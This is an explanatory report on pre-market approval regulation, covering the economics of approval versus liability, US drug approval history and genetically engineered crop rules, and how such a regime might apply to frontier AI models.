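# Pre-market approval of new technologies and its application to AI models

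## What approval before sale is and what it trades off

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. Governments use it for new medicines, the riskiest medical devices, passenger aircraft and, in many countries, genetically engineered crops. Most other goods, including furniture and software, go on sale without prior approval, and the law deals with any harm afterwards through lawsuits, fines and recalls.

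Approval before sale came late in the history of regulation. According to *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), courts first made firms pay for damage, and officials later gained the power to order dangerous products off the market. The regulatory agencies of the twentieth century then required firms in some industries to get approval before selling their products. The best known of these agencies is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines. People who propose similar approval for artificial intelligence (AI) usually have the FDA in mind. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval might work for the most advanced AI models, calls for "earnest consideration" of the idea. Libertarian writers and organisations opposed it from the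 start.

### Approval and its neighbours

Much of that debate relied on loose analogy. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) instead defines an FDA-style regime as approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, usually sale, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The firm submits its evidence as a dossier, a file of test results and other documents that is enormous for a new drug.

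Approval before sale needs both required tests and a power to refuse. Without required tests, a power to refuse is only a barrier to entry, like a limit on the number of taxis in a city. Required tests amount to a reporting duty if the government can't block a product because of the results. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, imposed this kind of duty. Developers of certain powerful models had to report test results to the government, but a model's release did not depend on the results.

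Several other arrangements also operate around the moment of release, and it is easy to confuse them with approval.

| Type of control | What the firm must do before release | Who judges the product | Can the state refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | Run required tests, submit a dossier, wait | The regulator | Yes |
| Filing (notification) | Inform the regulator | The regulator, if anyone | Only if the law adds that power |
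| Conformity assessment | Check the product against set standards | Often the producer, sometimes a private body | Usually not in advance |
| Voluntary consultation | Nothing, though it may ask for an opinion | The regulator, on the firm's data | No |
| Licence for a firm or person | Show general competence | The regulator judges the holder, not each product | It can refuse the holder |
| Liability | Nothing | A court, once harm has occurred | No |

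A regime's legal label is a poor guide to how it works in practice. A filing system whose officials can leave an application unanswered for a year may hold up products as firmly as a formal veto, and a consultation may be voluntary in law even though customers would refuse to buy any product that had skipped it. Governments can also combine several rows of the table. The FDA approves drugs, inspects the factories that make them and collects reports of side effects, and patients can still sue. Lawyers and economists call rules that apply before release *ex ante* regulation and those that apply afterwards *ex post* regulation. Collecting evidence of harm once a product is on sale is called post-market surveillance.

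Any regime that reviews some products and not others also needs a regulatory trigger, the feature that brings a product under review. The trigger can be how the product was made, what it does, or how large it is. If the trigger is a new production method, the regime reviews harmless products made that way and misses dangerous ones made by older methods. If the trigger is what the product does, someone has to know the product's properties before the review meant to discover them. Size is easy to measure, but it indicates danger only as long as the large products are the dangerous ones.

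### The burden of proof and the two errors

Approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the firm, which cannot sell a product until it has shown that the product is good enough. Under liability or recall, a product stays on the market until a victim or an official can show that it does harm, so the firm can keep selling it while nobody knows whether it is harmful.

The regulator can then approve a harmful product (a false approval) or reject a safe one (a false rejection). Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, respectively, if the starting assumption is that the product is not good enough. Delaying a useful product counts as a false rejection while the delay lasts, because the product cannot be sold in the meantime.

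Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) gives drug examples of both approving a harmful product and delaying a useful one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among its users as in the comparison group. An FDA epidemiologist estimated that choosing Vioxx over similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in five years. The physician William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that Wardell's estimate isn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no attempt to replicate it.

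This difference in the quality of the evidence is typical. People harmed by an approved product turn up in trials, hospitals and courtrooms, but most people who would have benefited from a refused one never find out. Carpenter and Ting left false rejections out of their statistics partly because, if every country wrongly refuses a drug, the information that would reveal the mistake is never produced. A regulator who cares about blame will therefore try harder to avoid wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whose decisions outsiders evaluate later, when the facts are clearer, and finds that she limits or delays approvals even when she is not waiting for new information.

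### Why a veto produces tests

Firms test their products even when no regulator requires it, but they stop when another test is no longer worth its cost to them. A regulator with a higher standard changes when they stop. Carpenter and Ting model this mechanism.

A firm has a product of uncertain quality and a private estimate of how good it is. The regulator doesn't know that estimate but can see every test the firm runs. At each stage, the firm may submit the product for approval, run another test at a cost, or give up. The firm gains from any product it sells, but the regulator gains only if the product's quality exceeds a threshold. Before testing, even a promising product's expected quality is below that threshold.

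Suppose one firm privately rates its promising product at 3 successes in 10, another rates its weaker product at 2 in 10, and the regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 0.32. If the regulator had no veto, both firms would launch immediately, because tests cost money and either product would earn something. With a veto, neither product can be approved untested. One successful test raises the promising product to 4 in 11, or 0.36, which meets the requirement. The weaker product rises only to 3 in 11, or 0.27, after one success, so it needs a second to reach 4 in 12, or 0.33.

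The regulator cannot tell from a single success whether a firm's product is good or weak. She can refuse some of these applications to discourage firms with weak products from applying, but then she also turns away some good products. Both errors therefore persist even under the best policy the model allows, and a stricter standard reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. The model also implies that the regulator can deter firms with the worst products but cannot reliably screen out products that fall just short of the standard, so approved products are often only as good as the standard requires.

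Most of the effect therefore comes from the process before the decision. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost does too, because the tests cost more than the regulator's verdict. They add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has a long-term incentive to keep a good reputation with the agency that must approve the next one. That incentive weakens once a drug is approved. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies five years later, according to a count by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

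### Checking first or paying afterwards

The threat of a lawsuit also gives firms a reason to be careful. The standard analysis of when that threat is enough is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984). Shavell identifies four factors: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

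His companion paper puts the first three into a small model. A firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The chance that a victim sues is q, and y is everything the firm owns. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability alone gives the right amount of care. If some victims cannot trace their injury to its source, or if h is larger than y, the firm takes too little care. A company with $1 billion in assets has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that costs $100 billion than one that costs $1 billion.

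In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), the regulator cannot tell one firm's risks from another's, so it sets a single standard to suit the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability where firms are unlikely to be sued (low q), have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause (low y), or pose similar risks, while liability works better where risks differ widely and firms can pay. Using both is often best, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

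Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine harmless products too. Once harm occurs, however, the legal process is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell's model leaves out learning. Its firms know how dangerous they are, but the maker of a new drug or aircraft often does not, and tests are a way to find out. Henry and colleagues analyze this problem in a paper published in its final form in 2022. In their model, evidence about a product accumulates first through costly tests before launch and then through experience on the market. An ideal planner would set three thresholds for confidence in the product. She would abandon the project if confidence fell below the lowest, launch if it rose above the highest, and withdraw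 the product after launch if confidence fell below the middle one. An unregulated firm earns the same whether or not the product is harmful, so it skips the tests, launches immediately and never withdraws the product.

Liability can correct this completely if the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, but often it does not. A vaccine, for example, also protects people who never buy it, and the manufacturer earns nothing from them. A firm that must pay for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit gives up on promising products too early. Henry and colleagues therefore conclude that authorisation does better than liability when the benefits to outsiders are large, and worse when they are small. They also find that where testing needs encouragement, the approval standard should be more lenient than the ideal planner's.

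They see the same pattern in practice, with ordinary products governed mostly by liability, aircraft by light certification plus liability, and drugs by heavy testing and rare liability. The fit is suggestive at best, since they rank the outside benefits of the three by judgement and do not measure them. The model also assumes that the firm can always pay and that withdrawal stops the harm. It therefore leaves out both Shavell's reason for checking first, which is that the harm may be too large for the firm to cover, and harm that continues after a recall. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) covers a harder case, in which new information arrives only after the activity has begun and undoing it by then is costly.

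### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a product will be useful for 60 months from today, until something better replaces it. It has a 90% chance of being safe and yielding benefits of 10 a month, and a 10% chance of yielding no benefits and doing harm H. A test takes six months, catches 80% of harmful products and never rejects a safe one. For simplicity, assume the test is free.

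If the product is safe, which has a 90% chance, waiting six months loses benefits of 10 a month, so the expected loss is 6 × 10 × 0.9 = 54. The product has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the test catches a harmful product 80% of the time. If H is the harm such a product would do, testing prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × H = 0.08H. The test is worth the wait only if 0.08H exceeds 54, which means H must exceed 675. That is somewhat more than the 600 in benefits that a safe product would deliver over its whole life.

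If the authorities can recall the product once harm appears, and a recall limits the loss to 30% of H, then testing averts only 0.024H and the threshold rises to 2,250. A good recall system is therefore a substitute for a check before release, so a product that nobody can recall needs the check at a much lower level of harm.

The quality of the test matters about as much. Without a recall, a test that catches only 40% of harmful products doubles the threshold, from 675 to 1,350. If the original test also rejects one safe product in twenty, the threshold rises from 675 to about 980.

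The same figures show the effect of Shavell's limit on assets. With a harm of 3,000 and no recall, the test costs 54 and averts 240 in expected harm to society. A firm that collects all the benefits but owns only 500 would save just 0.08 × 500 = 40 in expected damages, so it does not test. No firm with less than 675 to lose would choose this test, however large the harm.

This reasoning assumes that someone can estimate the 90%, the 80% and H. That is roughly possible for a drug, because similar molecules have been through decades of trials. For other products, people disagree about the numbers and therefore about the answer.

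### AI models: the basic terms

An AI model here means a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers produce these numbers by training the model. During training, a program running on thousands of specialised chips processes vast amounts of text, images and other data, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they learn much of what it can do only by trying it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

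Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some have fixed questions and a score, like an exam. In red-teaming, another common form, testers try to make the model produce something harmful.

A developer can release a model in two ways, and the difference matters for the 30% in the example above. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

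A model can also change after release. Fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training that adapts a model to a task, can remove safeguards as well as add skills. Other companies build software that lets a model search the web, run programs or work through a long task by itself. Carpenter and Ezell ask when such changes make a new product that would need its own approval, a question that rarely arises for a drug molecule.

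Finally, a model can pose risks before anyone outside the company has access to it. Developers use new models in their own work, often for months, and a regulator that can only block sales cannot stop this internal deployment. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf harms hardly anyone, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but a thief can copy a model's weights and run the model elsewhere. They therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval at an earlier stage than release, for a large training run or even for operating the data centre where it takes place.

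## New drugs in the United States

American drug law requires a company to get the FDA's agreement before it first gives a new substance to a person, usually about a decade before it can sell the drug.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals to learn how the body absorbs it, which organs it damages and at what dose. Since 2022 the law has also explicitly accepted results from cell cultures and computer models. The company then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) with these results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA blocks it.

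Preparing an IND takes far longer than the 30-day review. On average, more than a year passes between a company's first meeting with the FDA about an IND and the final submission, according to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by leaving out manufacturing data that a first trial does not need. It also proposes a pilot in which a company prepares its application with a research institution and submits it in parts. The FDA (2026) opened this pilot to applicants in September.

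Human trials run in three phases. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association, reports how long each phase took and how many drugs passed it from 2011 to 2020. The table combines the report's averages with the usual trial sizes.

| Stage | Participants | What it measures | Average time | Share that move on |
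|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100, usually healthy | Toxicity and tolerable dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First signs of benefit, side effects, best dose | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment, less common side effects | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Application and review | None | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 1.3 years | 91% |

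Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 15 reach phase 3, 9 reach an application for approval and 8 reach the market. The FDA's final decision stops fewer than one of the 100. Nearly all the others that never reach the market drop out during testing, some because the company expects too little profit.

The application contains the trial results, the manufacturing data and the proposed label. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete and then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. Its doctors and statisticians reanalyse the patient data, and its inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The agency may also ask a committee of outside experts to vote, but it doesn't have to follow the result. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing what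 is missing, and the company can try again. If the FDA misses its deadline, the company has to keep waiting for a decision.

Trials are too small to settle every question about safety before approval. A trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one user in 1,000, but only a 26% chance if the side effect affects one in 10,000. Companies must therefore report side effects after launch, and the FDA can require further studies, add warnings to the label or withdraw the drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Three left the market for safety reasons, and 71 in all had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or an FDA safety alert. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

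### How the powers grew

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government intervene only after a drug was on sale. Journalists had exposed popular remedies that contained undeclared alcohol and opiates, and government chemists could by then analyse the contents of such products. Officials could seize a drug if it was impure or if its label misstated the contents, but they had no comparable way to show whether it worked. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the act did not cover false claims to cure a disease, and a 1912 amendment covered them only if the government could prove intent to defraud.

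In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Massengill had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The FDA could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Pharmacologists quickly confirmed in animals that the solvent was the poison, so a cheap animal test before sale would have prevented the deaths.

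In 1938, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

Frances Kelsey, who had worked on the sulfanilamide research as a student, was an FDA reviewer when the application for thalidomide arrived in September 1960. The sedative was already popular in West Germany. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began again. In late 1961, while she was still asking about reports of nerve damage, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given tablets to more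 than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which did not then require the agency's permission.

The thalidomide scandal revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver and won it the votes to pass. Kefauver had wanted reform for other reasons, having spent years investigating drug prices and worthless medicines. The resulting law of October 1962 brought human trials under FDA control, ended automatic approval, and required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The evidence requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it off the American market.

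The reform was feasible because researchers had learned how to measure effectiveness. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or another treatment, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Britain's Medical Research Council had made the method famous in 1948 with a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed together with such methods, and that its system of phases owed much to work at the National Cancer Institute. The FDA took "substantial evidence" to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, from the health news site STAT.

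The new effectiveness standard also applied to drugs already on sale. Expert panels reviewed those that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, when manufacturers had to show only that a drug was safe. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, nearly a third, ineffective for the uses their makers claimed.

### What the 1962 law cost

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much of the fall was due to the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted an equation to data from before 1962 that predicted the annual number of new drugs, mainly from the size of the prescription market. The equation predicted that, without the law, new drugs would have continued to appear at a rate of roughly 40 a year. The actual number was about 16.

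Peltzman then looked for an offsetting benefit. If many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors should have learned this and stopped prescribing them, so sales of a typical new drug should have held up better after 1962 than before. He found little evidence of this. He concluded that the law had, on balance, cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

His projection attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries or have become more cautious after thalidomide. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain, which had only a lighter, partly voluntary safety review. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.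 On that evidence, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and something else accounted for the rest of the decline.

The other weakness is in the estimate of benefits, which assumes that doctors notice when a drug does not work. The review of older drugs suggests that doctors often did not notice, since many of the products it found ineffective had been on sale for decades. Peltzman's calculation also leaves out the value of the knowledge that required trials produce. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this knowledge as the FDA's main achievement and cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that little was known about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to enter the market. Peltzman's figure for lost innovation is therefore probably too high, and his figure for benefits too low, but neither correction shows that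 the law did more good than harm.

### Drug lag, fees and deadlines

Delays to existing drugs were easier to document than drugs that were never invented. William Wardell, the physician who estimated how many people died because a beta-blocker arrived late, compared the new drugs introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States, and more of the drugs available in both countries had reached Britain first. Critics called this the "drug lag". In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, complained that Congress had often investigated the agency for approving a drug but never, as far as he could find, for failing to approve one.

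Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The FDA had been slower than Europe but became faster. For new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015, the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency, as Downing, Zhang and Ross reported in 2017. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them leverage over their regulator.

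*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales to value earlier access and estimated that faster approval gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the harm was 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The estimated gain is much larger than the harm, but the harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

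Review deadlines may themselves create safety risks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992, FDA approvals clustered in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues corrected several entries but kept their conclusion.

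A later study of 222 drugs by Downing and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction, with 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near a deadline. It also found fewer than half as many among drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days. A quick review is therefore not dangerous in itself, perhaps because reviewers finish early when the evidence is clear. The risk seems to rise when reviewers must decide a hard case by a fixed date, though neither study can rule out that these drugs would have had more safety problems anyway.

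In June 2025 the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that companies with a "national priority voucher" would get a decision on their drug much faster, within one or two months. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of the five aims listed in the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative breakthrough, meeting a large unmet need, moving production to the United States and making medicines more affordable. Companies submitted their data in parts before the formal application. The usual reviewers then discussed their recommendation with a council of senior officials. Legal standards stayed the same, and the FDA reserved the right to take longer if it found problems.

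Under the scheme, the agency approved the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after filing, according to *FDA Unveils Ultra-Rare Therapy Path, Fast-Tracks Lung Drug*, from the regional news site MyChesCo. By November 2026 it had issued 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The median time to a first safety event is 4.2 years, so it is too early to tell whether the approvals were sound.

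Most of the objections concerned who chose the drugs. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports complaints that officials handpicked them, that political appointees sat on the council and that companies that had met President Trump's demands got preferential treatment. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, pointed out that many of the drugs might have qualified for older fast routes. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says the programme continues. Makary had launched it through a web page of questions and answers. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress in July that this page was not official policy.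 A company that had planned a ten-year project around the shorter deadline would therefore have had little assurance that the deadline would still apply.

### How strict the proof should be

Review time is a small part of the ten years. The amount of evidence the FDA demands matters more. For most of its history, the agency has applied roughly the same statistical standard to every disease. Under that standard, a trial succeeds if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing results at least as good.

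Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that percentage should be if the aim is to do the least harm. In simplified form, they minimise

P(useless) · α · c₁ + P(works) · β · c₂

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a good one fails it. c₁ is the harm from a useless drug's side effects, and c₂ is the harm from the illness and death that a good drug would have prevented. In a trial of a given size, reducing α increases β, so the best α depends on how c₁ compares with c₂. The paper estimates both harms from data on the burden of 25 of the most lethal diseases and also lets the size of the trial vary.

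For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best α was between 24 and 28%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. But the calculation assumes that the standard doesn't affect which drugs companies submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a lower standard attracts weaker products, and an α of 25% would give every company with a useless cancer drug a one in four chance of approval. There is still a case for varying the standard between diseases, but these particular percentages may be wrong.

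In practice the FDA already varies its demands by changing the number of trials it requires. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of biological medicines, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default for all new drugs. Requiring two trials reduces the chance that a useless drug passes from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, since it would have to pass both by chance (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that this protection mattered when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked. They say that biological evidence now gives more reason to expect success before a trial begins, and that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

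Prasad and Makary's argument for requiring only one trial depends on how many of the drugs that reach a final trial work. Suppose half do, and a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. With one trial, about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one drug in ten works, that share rises to 20%. A second trial would cut it to under 1%, but would also raise the share of working drugs that fail from 10% to 19%. One trial is therefore enough where the biology is well understood, but risky where it is not. Prasad and Makary partly accept this, and would still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a short-term or indirect effect.

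The new default is a smaller change than it sounds. The law has allowed approval based on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, according to *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already, so the change mainly affects drugs for common diseases, according to the managed-care journal AJMC. More people take these drugs than take drugs for cancer or rare diseases.

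Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials questioned how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Diamantas has since said in a letter that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad are not statements of policy. Al-Faruque's account of the letter does not mention the one-trial article.

For the rarest diseases, even one conventional trial may be impossible because there are too few patients to divide into groups. In 2025 the FDA introduced a process for telling companies in advance what other evidence it will accept for very rare conditions with a known genetic cause. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on treatments made for individual patients, such as some forms of gene editing. In October the FDA (2026) began a broader revision of its rare-disease rules with a public consultation.

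### Approval first, proof later

Another way to shorten the wait is to approve a drug on early evidence and require more afterwards. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die before trials ended protested outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a company use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. HIV drugs were judged by the number of certain immune cells in the blood, and cancer drugs are often judged by whether tumours shrink. A trial can show such changes in months, whereas a difference in survival may take years to appear. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

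Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry a confirmatory trial, which costs money and can only put existing sales at risk. Patients may also refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Moore and Furberg found that companies had fulfilled few of their follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008. They also found that drugs on the FDA's faster routes had been tested for effectiveness in a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for drugs under standard review. Missing follow-up studies therefore matter more for drugs approved through the faster routes.

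By 2022 the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 applications, and 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, according to the health department's inspector general. For 35 of these, at least one trial was past its original completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had been on the market for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% to full approval, but only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. For some of the others, the agency had accepted a second surrogate measure as confirmation.

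Withdrawing a drug that fails its confirmatory trial can take years. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Insurers sometimes act sooner. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it removed a protein from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for it outside clinical trials. Few patients took the drug, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. The AI Now Institute calls such refusals by doctors and insurers a second line of defence when the regulator has not been rigorous enough.

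In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants such an approval, while the company still needs its permission to sell the drug. It also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not run it with due diligence.

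## Genetically engineered crops in the United States

Congress has never passed a law on the safety of genetically engineered crops, although it rewrote the drug laws after disasters. Developers make these crops by changing a plant's DNA in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. When companies began to develop them in the 1980s, the Reagan administration decided that existing laws on pests, pesticides and food gave the government enough power to regulate them.

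### Three agencies and one maize plant

The White House science office set out this arrangement in 1986 in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) guards against plants that could harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that make their own pesticide, and the FDA oversees food and animal feed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle of the framework was to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, regardless of how they were made.

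The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred is taking a maize called COR121 through this system. The plant makes one protein that protects it from certain caterpillars and another that helped the developers identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA. The process for maize of this kind has six steps.

| Step | Agency | Does the law require it? | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial permit or notification | USDA | Yes, if the plant meets USDA's trigger | The plant will stay confined to the trial |
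| Experimental use permit | EPA | Yes, for trials on more than 10 acres | The trial will not cause unreasonable harm |
| Petition for nonregulated status | USDA | Yes, to end the need for permits | The plant is no more of a pest risk than ordinary maize |
| Pesticide registration | EPA | Yes | No unreasonable harm to people or the environment, given the benefits |
| Limit on the pesticide in food, or an exemption | EPA | Yes | Reasonable certainty that eating it does no harm |
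| Food and feed consultation | FDA | No | The food is as safe as food from ordinary maize |

For field trials of familiar crops, a developer can often notify USDA and follow standard conditions. Other trials need a permit with its own conditions. After the trials, the developer petitions USDA to release the plant from its rules. The developer bears the burden of proof, according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, reports that USDA opened the petition for COR121 to public comment in November 2026, along with a draft assessment in which it found no likely increase in plant pest risk. If USDA reaches the same conclusion in its final assessment, it must release the plant and has no power to regulate it afterwards.

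The EPA's review is the closest of the three to drug approval. Legally, the pesticide is the protective protein together with the genetic material that produces it. The company tests whether the protein poisons mice, how quickly digestive fluids break it down, whether it resembles known allergens, and whether it harms bees and other insects that are not pests. The EPA can refuse registration or attach conditions. It usually requires farmers to plant some ordinary maize as well, which slows the spread of insects that can survive the protein.

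The FDA leaves the pesticidal protein to the EPA and reviews the rest of the plant, such as its nutrients and natural toxins. The company submits a summary of its data, and if the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has no further questions. That letter is not an approval, and a company may legally sell the crop without it. Still, nearly every engineered plant has gone through this consultation. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by the staff of a commission that Congress created, reports that developers regard the consultation as a de facto requirement. Institute for Progress' *Unlocking American Agricultural Innovation* (2022), from a think tank that favours lighter rules, attributes this to the FDA's power over food already on sale.

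Even after the United States permits a crop, American farmers often cannot plant it until the main importing countries approve it too, because those countries can turn away shipments containing crops they have not approved.

### What brings a plant under review

The EPA's steps for engineered plants apply only to those that make a pesticide, and the FDA's consultation is voluntary, so USDA's review is the only mandatory one for many engineered crops. USDA had legal authority over plant pests, meaning organisms that injure plants, which did not obviously include crops such as maize. Its 1987 rules brought engineered plants under review by treating them as possible pests if their makers had used genetic material from a plant pest.

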